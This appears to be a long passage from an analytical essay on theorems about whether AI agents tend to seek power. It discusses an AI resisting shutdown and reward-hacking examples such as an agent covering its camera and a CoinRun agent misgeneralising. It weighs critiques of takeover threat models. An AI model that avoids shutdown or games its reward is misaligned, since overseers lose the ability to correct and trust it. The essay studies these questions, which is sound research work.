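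A minimiser, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility, also survives in four of the six orders and dies in the two that give the ghost a utility of 0. Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, so the same argument applies with the signs reversed. Since a minimiser is as bad at getting utility as an agent can be, survival in most orders can't depend on choosing well.

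### The definitions and the theorem

Let A contain only the ghost, and let B contain the two fruits. As before, p(A | θ) is the probability of ending up in A. In the table, θ is a utility function, but it could be anything with permutable parts. If only some parameters are possible, the orbit of θ (Definition 3.1) contains only those.

Definition 3.2 states what it means for B to win by a factor of n. In every orbit,

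(number of members with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of members with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ))

The 2021 paper uses "most" in this sense, with n = 1. Of the maximiser's six orders, four lead to survival and two do not, so survival is twice as common (4 ≥ 2 × 2).

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B (Definition 3.3) if there is a single permutation φ such that whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), applying φ to θ gives p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ). Proposition 3.4 then implies that, in every orbit, p(B | θ) exceeds p(A | θ) for at least as many θ as the reverse.

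To get larger majorities, Turner and Tadepalli ask for n permutations in each orbit instead of one. Definition 3.5 sets three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted parameters are all possible ones.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 says that B wins by a factor of n for any procedure that meets these conditions.

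Suppose m members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into m different members that favour B, since a permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one. The third condition ensures that these n batches don't overlap, so at least n × m members of the orbit favour B. Proposition 3.4 is the case n = 1.

The theorem fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial procedure whose parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, cherry and apple. The procedure favours the ghost for 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and the fruits for the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's turns each fatal arrangement into a safe one. But both swaps produce the same three safe arrangements, so the orbit splits evenly between fatal and safe. With a maximiser, the two swaps produce different safe arrangements,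 because one moves the highest utility to the cherry and the other moves it to the apple.

The second condition matters when we know something about the parameter. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that learns a reward function during training and then meets an unfamiliar situation. The paper counts only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Rearranging the rewards of states the agent never visited does not change its training, so the rearranged functions stay in the set.

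In the new situation, the agent can shut down or carry on. Suppose a reward function makes shutting down optimal. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down stops being optimal, provided that the repeat visits are worth more in total than a single visit on the first step. For example, if the agent reaches a room on its third step and stays there, its visits are worth γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) times as much as one visit on the first step, which is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.62. With ten such states, at least ten compatible reward functions make carrying on optimal for every one that makes shutting down optimal.

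The numbers depend partly on how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. Their agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas the agent in the 2021 model collects the off state's reward at every step. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training, and that training selects at random from the compatible reward functions. They would like future work to relax these assumptions.

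### Rules that don't maximise

Utility doesn't appear in the proof of Theorem 3.6, so the result holds for any way of choosing that meets the theorem's conditions, including several that people have studied. A *Boltzmann* chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and the "temperature" T sets how random the choice is. A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. A best-of-two chooser draws two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better.

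The table's middle columns give the probability of survival when the ghost is worth 10, 5 or 0. Each column covers two of the six orders.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Survival wins / ties / loses | Average probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
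| Satisficer, threshold 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 / 4 / 0 | 2/3 |
| Best of two | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 2/3 |
| Random outcome | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 2/3 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 |

In this example, a satisficer, which is content with "good enough", never favours death, which would close off its other options. When the ghost is worth 10 or 5, it is one of two acceptable outcomes, and the satisficer chooses between them by coin toss. When the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer avoids it. Lowering the threshold to 0 makes every outcome acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like the random chooser. Raising it above 5, but no higher than 10, leaves one acceptable outcome, so the satisficer behaves like the maximiser.

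Turner and Tadepalli work through this example with a threshold of 3, which gives the same results. They say in their caption that two thirds of the orders strictly favour a fruit under each of the four rules they tabulate, but for the satisficer only one third do, and the rest are ties. This mistake doesn't affect their theorem, because Definition 3.2 doesn't count ties.

The Boltzmann chooser behaves almost like the maximiser at T = 1. It becomes more random at higher temperatures, and above about T = 10.4 it picks the ghost less than half the time, even when the ghost is worth 10. Survival is then the more likely outcome in all six orders.

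Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizing* in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantilizer starts with a weight on each option, ranks the options by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q according to those weights. With equal weights in Pac-Man, a quantilizer matches the maximiser when q is one third and the satisficer when q is two thirds. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for equal weights, and conjecture that it holds as long as every option in the larger set has at least as much weight as every option in the smaller one. A quantilizer's safety is supposed to come from well-chosen weights, such as how often people take each option, so the equal-weight result is limited evidence about whether quantilizers are safe.

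All these rules pass for the same reason. Take any utility function u under which a rule favours the ghost, and let u′ be the function with the ghost's and cherry's utilities swapped. Then

p(fruit | u′) ≥ p(cherry | u′) = p(ghost | u) > p(fruit | u) ≥ p(cherry | u) = p(ghost | u′)

The two equalities hold because exchanging the utilities of two outcomes also exchanges the probabilities that the rule assigns them. The strict inequality is the assumption that the rule favours the ghost under u. The other two inequalities hold because picking the cherry is one way of picking a fruit. This is the same chain as in the proof for optimal agents, with probabilities in place of best values.

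Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for every decision rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the larger set of options contains enough copies of the smaller one. Such rules include choosing the outcome with utility closest to 5, and maximising or satisficing depending on a coin toss.

They also conjecture that the result extends to planners that stop early. Value iteration, a standard planning method, improves its estimates each round and eventually finds an optimal policy. If the conjecture is right, stopping it after a long but finite time would still tend to produce power-seeking policies.

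### Why the average is two thirds

Every rule in the table except the one that always picks the ghost gives survival an average probability of exactly two thirds. The derivation below is not Turner and Tadepalli's, but it uses a property they prove.

The property is that the rule ignores the labels on the outcomes. For every outcome o, utility function u and permutation φ,

p(o | u) = p(φ(o) | φ·u)

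Suppose such a rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b and the one worth 0 with probability c. These probabilities are the same in all six orders, because the orders differ only in which outcome has which utility. They add up to 1. The ghost has each of the three utilities in two orders, so the average probability of death is

(2a + 2b + 2c)/6 = 1/3

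The average probability of survival is therefore 2/3. It doesn't depend on the values of a, b and c, so it is the same whether the rule favors high, middling or low utilities.

Death wins in at most two of the six orders of a, b and c. It beats survival only if the ghost's probability is above one half, and at most one of the three numbers can be above one half. If one is, death wins in the two orders where the ghost has that probability, and survival wins in the other four. If none is, death never wins.

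With more outcomes, the average survival rate is the share of outcomes that require staying alive. Suppose Pac-Man can reach 1,000 end points, one of which is being eaten by the ghost. He will survive 99.9% of the time on average under any rule that ignores the end points' labels and can reach all of them, even a rule that minimises utility.

Tarsney makes a related argument about an agent whose utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same under any permutation. If the options that follow one choice are a permuted version of those that follow another, the agent is equally likely to make either choice. To show that the agent strictly favours one choice, he instead requires that one set of options contain a permuted copy of the other in its interior.

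The averaging argument can fail in several ways, such as when the rule selects no outcome. If the satisficer's threshold is 11, no outcome is good enough, and Turner and Tadepalli's formula gives every outcome a probability of 0.

The options may also not be interchangeable. Suppose Pac-Man can't choose his fruit. If he survives, he can take a path that leads to the cherry 70% of the time and the apple 30% of the time, or a path with the odds reversed. Survival offers two options and death offers one. Suppose the ghost, cherry and apple have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. When the ghost is worth 9, the better path has an expected utility of 7, so a maximiser picks the ghost. He also picks it when it is worth 10, so he dies in four of the six orders. Having more options on one side is not enough, which is why the theorem about expected utility requires copies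 and swaps that leave the full set of options unchanged. Swapping the ghost with the cherry would turn certain death into a certain cherry, which is not one of Pac-Man's options.

A rule that uses utilities can still treat labels unequally. A satisficer could check the nearest outcome first and stop at the first one worth at least 5. The ghost is nearest, so this satisficer dies in the four orders that make the ghost worth 10 or 5. It has the same threshold as the satisficer in the table but the opposite tendency.

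### Choosers without utilities

Turner and Tadepalli's numerical chooser goes to the ghost, and dies, only on input 1. The permutations rearrange the six possible inputs, which form a single orbit. Swapping 1 with any of the other five turns the fatal input into a safe one. Survival is therefore five times as common as death across the orbit, and its average probability is 5/6.

The chooser has no model of the maze and no notion of what a ghost is, yet it has an orbit-level tendency to survive.

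That tendency comes from the list of which number leads where. If we reverse the list, so that only 1 leads to a fruit, the chooser tends to die by five to one, although the maze hasn't changed. A rule that ignores labels can't depend on such a list, so its majority has to come from the outcomes themselves.

A chooser that always goes to the cherry also meets the definition of retargetability, because the definition sets a condition only for parameters that favour the ghost, and this chooser has none. The random chooser qualifies for the same reason, and Turner and Tadepalli call it "trivially" retargetable. But changing the parameter can't redirect either of them. The formal term therefore includes systems that can't be redirected, and finding that a system tends to survive doesn't show that it is flexible.

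In another respect, "retargetable" is narrower than "easy to redirect". Suppose a chooser goes to the ghost on inputs 1 to 5 and to the cherry on 6. Anyone who wants it to survive can enter 6, so it is easy to redirect, but it isn't retargetable from the ghost to the fruits because no permutation turns five different numbers into 6.

An orbit-level tendency to survive can also coexist with a high chance of death. Suppose a chooser always dies when the ghost has the highest utility, and otherwise survives with a probability of 51%. Survival is more likely than death in four of the six orders, as it is for the maximiser, but the chooser's average probability of survival is only 34%. The averaging argument doesn't apply to this chooser because it doesn't ignore labels.

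These majorities need not line up like preferences either. Suppose a chooser has three possible inputs and picks each outcome with these probabilities:

| Input | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The ghost beats the cherry on two inputs out of three, the cherry beats the apple on two, and the apple beats the ghost on two. Each outcome has an average probability of one third, so these wins don't show that the chooser prefers any outcome to another.

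Thorstad argues that power-seeking theorems don't establish a strong enough version of instrumental convergence to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. He focuses on the 2021 model, but the 2022 theorem doesn't remove this difficulty. Although it covers many more decision procedures, its conclusion about each is still a count over parameters.

### Random destinations and random button-presses

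The random chooser in the table favours survival in all six orders. But a Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random usually dies early. Turner and Tadepalli liken the random chooser to someone driving to a random destination, and the button-presser to someone turning the steering wheel at random.

Suppose Pac-Man must pass ten junctions, each with two exits, one of which leads to a ghost. Of the three possible outcomes, one is being caught and the other two lie beyond the junctions. If he picks exits at random, he gets through with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If he instead picks an outcome at random and then takes the exits that lead to it, he survives two times out of three. The second method takes no skill in choosing an outcome, but it does take skill to reach one beyond the junctions, because very few sequences of button presses lead there.

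The same distinction applies to rules that respond to rewards. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* who has five possible first moves and will die unless he goes down. If we assign rewards to the moves and he takes the best-rewarded one, the assignments that lead him to another move outnumber those that lead him down by four to one. If we instead reward the places where he might end up, he tends to go down, because he has to stay alive to reach most of them. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure that can be redirected only among immediate actions less worrying but also less useful.

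The result can also hold for an agent that has to learn the rewards. One example is a learner that gets 100 tries at choosing among five moves with fixed rewards. It usually repeats whichever move looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries another. After the last try, it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it finds the best move is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 92% when ε is 0.1. Swapping the rewards of two moves therefore usually swaps which one it learns. As a result, for any four moves, four times as many assignments of the rewards make it likely to settle on one of them as make it likely to settle on the fifth. The argument would fail for a learner that began with a strong bias towards one move and hardly ever experimented, since it would keep repeating that move under almost any rewards.

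### Why imitation escapes

An imitator has this kind of bias by design. Suppose a Pac-Man learns to copy recordings of a player who always runs into the ghost. His behaviour depends on the recordings, not on a utility function, so he will still run into the ghost if we swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry. The theorem doesn't cover him, for the same reason it doesn't cover the stubborn chooser.

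If the player in the recordings always eats the cherry, the imitator survives. He then satisfies the definition trivially, as the always-cherry chooser does. But he survives because the player did, not because of the number of outcomes on each side. Adding a thousand fruits to the maze would not make either imitator more likely to live.

The imitator escapes the result only if we treat the utility function as the parameter. We could instead let θ be the recordings and permute the outcomes they show. Runs to the ghost would become runs to the cherry or the apple, and a faithful imitator would follow them, so it would survive in two thirds of the variants, just as the maximiser does. How much that count matters depends on how people choose the recordings, and they rarely choose them by permuting outcomes. A Pac-Man that copies a player who hoards power will hoard power too, and we can predict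 that from the recordings without a theorem.

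## Does the tendency lie in the procedure, the environment or the count of objectives?

A Pac-Man that copies recordings tends to survive if we permute the outcomes in the recordings, but not if we permute a utility function it never uses. The Pac-Man is the same in both cases, so it can't be quite right to locate a power-seeking tendency in the decision procedure.

Turner and colleagues traced the tendency to the environment, whose symmetries make one set of options a copy of part of another. Turner and Tadepalli traced it to the procedure, which has to be retargetable. Both results also depend on how one counts objectives, and a short formula shows all three parts at once. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger, and give each parameter setting θ a weight w(θ), with the weights adding up to 1. Then

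share favouring B = Σ w(θ), summed over every θ for which p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)

The procedure determines p, and the environment determines what A and B contain. Whoever counts the objectives chooses their weights, and the theorems give every member of an orbit the same weight.

### Changing one part at a time

This example again uses the robot in the hall. The rewards for off, kitchen and garden are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the discount rate is above one half. Each row after the first in the table makes one change.

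| Change | Orders in which it avoids the switch | Chance that it avoids the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| The robot always presses the switch | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Someone locks the garden | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |
| Designers put the 10 on off nine times in ten | 4 of 6 | 1/10 |

The robot that always presses the switch is the stubborn chooser in another setting. Turner and Tadepalli also give a less artificial example. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It never encounters the rewards beyond that room, so they can't affect what it learns, and no rearrangement of the rewards will get it out.

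Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The player earns a different positive reward for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies further on. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or the player would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two rewards therefore makes it leave. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more thoroughly, to be even easier to redirect, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, the procedure contributes to the tendency partly through its skill.

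A procedure doesn't have to respond to its parameter, though, as the random chooser showed. The theorem rules out only procedures that keep choosing from the smaller set when the parameter changes.

If the garden is locked, each side has only one place to end up, so no rule that ignores labels produces a majority. A rule that uses labels can still produce one, but not because of the number of options on each side.

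The robot with the careful designers is the same machine in the same building as the unchanged robot. It avoids the switch under the same four orders, so the theorem holds for it too. It usually switches itself off because its designers rarely choose those four orders. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that they ignore this when they say "most".

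### One finished policy has no orbit

Turner and Tadepalli write that retargetability is a property of the process that trains a policy, and that power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. For example, the robot's printed card lists a route for every possible set of rewards, and the card as a whole has an orbit-level tendency to avoid the switch. A single line cut from the card, such as "corridor, then kitchen", is a finished policy. A robot given only that line follows the same route however the rewards are rearranged, so there are no differing choices to count.

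We can still ask whether the slip's policy seeks power, by which Turner and Tadepalli mean that it leads to states with high POWER. POWER is an average over reward functions, which need not resemble any purpose the policy had. Walking into the corridor would therefore count as seeking power even if someone had written the slip by tossing coins.

For a training process, the theorem compares the probabilities of different courses of play as θ varies. This gives a reason to expect certain behavior from a policy that nobody has trained yet. Once the policy exists, its actual behavior is much better evidence. Similarly, knowing that five of a die's six faces show more than 1 helps someone predict a roll, but after the roll they can look at the result.

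Some trained systems do still have inputs that can be permuted. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. The user can redirect such a system even after training. If the instruction is to fetch the most expensive item on a price list, shuffling the prices changes what the agent fetches. Whether a system has an orbit therefore depends on which of its inputs can still be changed.

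The reward used in training is also distinct from whatever the trained policy pursues. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli summarise an argument from Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Rewards modify a network during training and so affect how it behaves in new situations, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward, particularly in situations unlike those it trained on. Turner has since criticised the 2021 paper for treating reward as what a trained agent pursues, and thinks the 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser degree.

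His criticism applies to the step from optimal policies to trained ones, not to the 2021 proofs, since an optimal policy maximises reward by definition. For a training process, the 2022 theorem requires only that rearranging the training rewards would suitably rearrange what the trained policies do, whether or not those policies pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that it would, though they call this speculation. They compare it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, rightly objects that this goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own argument.

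### From serving a goal to pursuing it

An optimal agent always does whatever earns the most reward, so Thorstad's distinction between serving a goal and pursuing it can't apply to such an agent and its own reward function. The distinction applies when the reward function represents only one of the things an agent cares about, just as money is only one of the things Thorstad cares about when he declines to rob the bank.

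We could reply that the reward function should include everything the agent cares about, including fairness. Thorstad is then one of the cases in which something else outweighs the money. This repairs the model but makes the objection more pressing, because we need to know how common such cases are among the agents people will actually build.

Thorstad adds that, besides a tendency to pursue power, the argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish this, because a harmless machine might also resist being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say we would want a robotic mapmaker to protect itself from deactivation. The theorems also don't rule out an agent that wants power in order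 to drink green tea or save whales.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's best-known example changes the environment. He takes the two-room model and replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but it can never leave. It does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Each room consists of an entrance and two states beyond it, so three dream states are enough to contain a copy of everything that either room offers. The 2021 theorem then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right, at every discount rate. Suppose the switch in the robot's building leads to eight dream states, and the robot can stay in any of them. A patient robot heads for the best of ten permanent places, eight of which are dreams, so if the rewards are all different, it goes to sleep in 80%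 of their arrangements.

Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two ways to respond. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case we could easily remedy the danger by providing one. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response, but he thinks it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown unpopular.

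The second answer does seem right, and we can calculate its effect. Suppose we count only reward functions that give all eight dream states the same reward. The robot then has three options to compare (dreaming, the kitchen and the garden), and dreaming ranks first in two of the six possible orders. The share of reward functions for which dreaming is best has fallen from 80% to 33%, with the same robot in the same building. This is consistent with Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which requires the permuted parameters to be possible ones.

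But the same doubt then applies to the options that an agent keeps by staying alive. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, partly because the player can have more combinations of points and items there. An agent that cares only about finishing the level doesn't care about most of those differences. The size of an option set therefore depends on which differences matter for the agent's objectives, as well as on the environment. This weakens claims about very large majorities of objectives more than the basic point that a dead player can do nothing.

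### Are permutations "motivationally inert"?

Thorstad also objects that permutations are motivationally inert, meaning that we can't learn how an agent will behave from facts about them. In his example from the eight-state model, an agent assigns 3 to off, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to the rest, and it shuts itself down. If we swap the values of off and R2, a reasonably patient agent goes right instead.

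These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%, which fits the earlier result that the figure can't exceed a quarter. But the agent in the example has only one of these arrangements, and the others don't affect its decision.

The count of objectives could still matter if it reflected which other agents people might easily have built. Thorstad doubts this too. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping was best in one of the two ways of assigning the original values to the options, and is now best in only 6 of 24, but adding these crimes to his options makes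 him hardly any more likely to commit one.

This shows that counting arrangements can be a terrible way to estimate probabilities, but not that training will give machines values like Thorstad's. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. But the agent might not choose to act on that conclusion, and Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in the 2024 paper.

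His evidence has the same limitation. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a system built on it would do with a real laboratory.

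### How likely are the other objectives?

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. They grant that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad calls the lack of assumptions about designers "designer neutrality", and insists that the claim of difficulty needs an argument.

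We can work out how much the designers would have to achieve. Suppose, as in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, that each reward function that favours shutdown has n variants that favour staying on, and that all these variants are different. Suppose also that each function that favours shutdown is at most r times as likely as any of its variants to be the agent's reward function. The variants' combined probability is then at least n/r times that of the functions that favour shutdown.

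In the two-room environment n is 3, so a majority is no longer guaranteed once r exceeds 3. If n were a million, designers could make each shutdown-favouring function a thousand times more likely than its variants, and staying on would still be at least a thousand times more likely than shutting down. But designers can make r as large as they like by writing in a large reward for being off. The theorems give values for n in particular environments and contain no estimate of r.

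Thorstad discusses examples of misdirected training. One agent's reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Both agents pursued something close to what their designers had rewarded, not randomly rearranged objectives.

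That supports Thorstad's complaint about equal counting, but it doesn't show that realistic objectives favour shutdown. An agent has to be switched on to collect keys, whether it collects them for their own sake or only to open chests. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. People mostly build machines to do things, so the objectives they choose may favour staying on even more often than permuted ones do. Replacing equal counting with informed weights could therefore strengthen the tendency rather than weaken it.

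Krakovna and Kramar try to improve the weights by counting only goals compatible with what the agent did in training. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level required the same behavior, so both goals were compatible with training. When testers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end, which showed that it had learned the wrong goal.

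In the earlier shutdown example with ten states that the agent can keep revisiting, their result means that at least ten in eleven of the compatible goals, or about 91%, lead it to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. To turn this share into a probability, they assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

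CoinRun, Krakovna and Kramar's own example, is a reason to doubt the uniform draw. Many reward functions fit the training data and assign arbitrary values to every unfamiliar state. An agent with one of those might have run anywhere once the coin moved, but the actual agent kept doing something simple that had worked before. Krakovna and Kramar have shown that training can leave the choice about shutdown open, which is worrying in itself, but their figure of 91% depends on the uniform draw.

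### Which conclusions need fewer assumptions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we can predict about an agent if we treat its desires as random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only a few predictions, namely that the agent will tend to preserve its options and its present goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doesn't count power-seeking among them.

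Turner and colleagues also derive a preference for keeping options open, so Gallow disagrees with them less than it first appears. He does disagree with their conjecture about accumulating resources at other agents' expense. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes between preserving an option and maximizing the chance that it remains. An agent could tend to do the first without taking extreme measures to protect its options.

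Tarsney argues more directly that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, with utilities attached to the final outcomes. He also concludes that, in this setting, some pairs of options can't be ranked by power without information about what the agent ultimately wants.

Permuting the outcomes can't settle which option is better in general, because that depends on how far apart the utilities are. Suppose Pac-Man can take a cherry for certain or toss a fair coin that gives him either the ghost or the apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the coin toss is better only when the cherry is worth 0, so the cherry is better in four of the six orders. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, the cherry is better only when it is worth 10, so the coin toss is better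 in four.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the limiting case, one choice would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, so no other choice could give it a higher expected utility, whatever its utility function. We don't need equal weights or a count of objectives to show this.

That is a strong argument, but it depends on what we include in an outcome. An agent might care about how it came by its power, as Thorstad cares about not having robbed a bank. One possible outcome is then that humans are well off and nobody seized control, which no agent can reach by seizing control. A choice that lets the agent bring about any physical state of the world can still prevent the outcome it most wants. So the argument applies to agents that care only about the state the world ends up in.

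### Where the tendency lies

A power-seeking tendency is a property of a decision procedure in an environment, given some weighting of the procedure's possible parameters. For rules that ignore how outcomes are labelled, the procedure must be able to reach the larger set of outcomes and must not stay fixed on the smaller one. The environment must offer more outcomes on one side, counting outcomes as different only if the objectives distinguish them. The weighting must not too heavily favour the parameters for which the tendency fails. The majorities in the theorems come from weighting parameters equally. Predicting how real systems behave requires weights based on how people design and train them.

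The phrase "located in the decision procedure" is therefore accurate about only one of the three parts, and it leaves out the environment and the count of objectives. It is most misleading when applied to a single trained system with a fixed policy. In a given situation, such a policy either seeks power or doesn't. A tendency in the training process is only a reason to expect one or the other before anyone has checked.

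## What do the theorems assume about the agent's knowledge?

One can specify a decision procedure, an environment and a weighting of objectives without saying what the agent believes. The 2021 theorems need a list of states and actions, the rule for what follows each action, a discount rate and a distribution over reward functions. The 2022 theorem needs only a set of parameter settings that one can permute, two sets A and B, and a function that returns a number for each set at each setting. Turner and Tadepalli add in a footnote that A and B don't have to be events with probabilities.

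A tipping tabletop has no beliefs, but it meets those conditions. Suppose it balances on a single post, and someone hangs weights of 10, 5 and 0 kilograms from three evenly spaced points on the rim, labelled "ghost", "cherry" and "apple". The point with the heaviest weight ends up lowest, and in four of the six possible arrangements that point is labelled with a fruit. The count is the same for a Pac-Man who maximises utility.

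The theorems don't require the agent to have a concept of itself either. In the 2021 model, off is a state that leads only to itself, and the proof doesn't depend on what the state is called. POWER in the 2021 paper is a quantity that a mathematician computes from outside. An optimal policy maximises reward, and it passes up POWER when seeking it would reduce reward. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in reply to researchers who suspected that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines like people. They explain power-seeking by symmetries in the environment, without reference to what the machine thinks.

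But a model can build in knowledge without giving it a symbol, and the definition of an optimal policy does this.

### The cheat sheet

An optimal policy is optimal under the true rules of the environment. The agent doesn't have to find this policy or have any reason to think it is the best.

Assuming that an agent is optimal builds in a lot of information about its environment. In the maze with ten junctions, where guessing almost always ends at a ghost, an optimal Pac-Man who wants a fruit takes the safe exit at every junction. His policy therefore contains the correct exit for all ten, even if nobody gave him a map.

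The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this as an objection in an online discussion with Turner. A tabular policy lists a move for every state, and Ngo called optimal tabular policies "a cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task. He thought they were different from intelligence, because finding one for anything like the real world would take unlimited computing power. Turner gave an example in the same discussion. If physics happened to grant godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, most optimal policies would perform the series at once, even though nobody knows what it is. Turner defended the study of optimal policies at the time, but has since written that Ngo was right. He still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions that an agent uses in its own planning.

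The result can depend on the information built into the agent. Suppose a maze has two corridors. The left one ends at a ghost, and the right one leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. Pac-Man maximises utility, but his map is reversed, so he expects the fruits on the left. Of the six ways he could rank the ghost, cherry and apple, four put a fruit first, which sends him left to his death, and two put the ghost first, which sends him right, where he survives. With a correct map and the same goals and reasoning, he would survive under four of the six rankings instead of two.

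Other mistakes don't change the number of orders in which Pac-Man dies. Suppose each outcome has its own corridor, and Pac-Man's only mistake is to confuse the ghost's corridor with the cherry's. He then dies in the two orders where the cherry is worth most and survives in the other four. This mistake is itself a permutation, so it changes only which orders are fatal.

The 2022 theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli's result for rules based on expected utility still uses the true probability of each outcome. A rule that relied on mistaken probabilities would need a separate check, as the back-to-front map shows.

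A model would have a separate symbol for the agent's beliefs if the agent couldn't see which state it was in. In such models, the agent usually chooses based on a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Turner and colleagues leave these environments to future work. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply their theorem to such environments when they have infinitely many states.

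### Whose uncertainty?

The distribution over reward functions can also describe beliefs, but it matters whose beliefs they are. Turner and colleagues describe it as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They mean the beliefs of people who are about to deploy a system without knowing exactly what extra rewards it will receive to guide its learning, or who are thinking about future systems whose details they don't know. Thorstad presents the same model with the beliefs belonging to the agent, writing that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions", where credences are degrees of belief.

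The formulas are the same either way, but their meaning changes. With uniform rewards, R1 has a POWER of 2/3 and off has a POWER of 1/2. The figure for R1 depends on the agent ending up in the better of R1 and R2, which makes sense if the agent acts on a definite reward function that we don't know.

An agent that is itself uncertain and never learns more has no reason to avoid the switch. It can't tell whether R1 or R2 is better, so it expects ½ per step from either, the same as from off. If it is patient, it still has a credence of about 0.47 that going right is optimal, against 0.24 for shutting down. But this doesn't help, because it doesn't know which of the two states to settle in.

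The difference of 1/6 between the two POWER figures is the value to this agent of learning its rewards before choosing. An agent that expected to learn them would have a good reason to keep its options open, much as people do while making up their minds. The theorems don't depend on this argument about what an agent believes and expects to learn, since they also cover a reward function that everyone knows.

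If we are the ones uncertain about the agent's objective, inspecting that objective would remove our uncertainty without changing the agent's behavior. But telling the agent its rewards could change what it does if the agent was uncertain about them.

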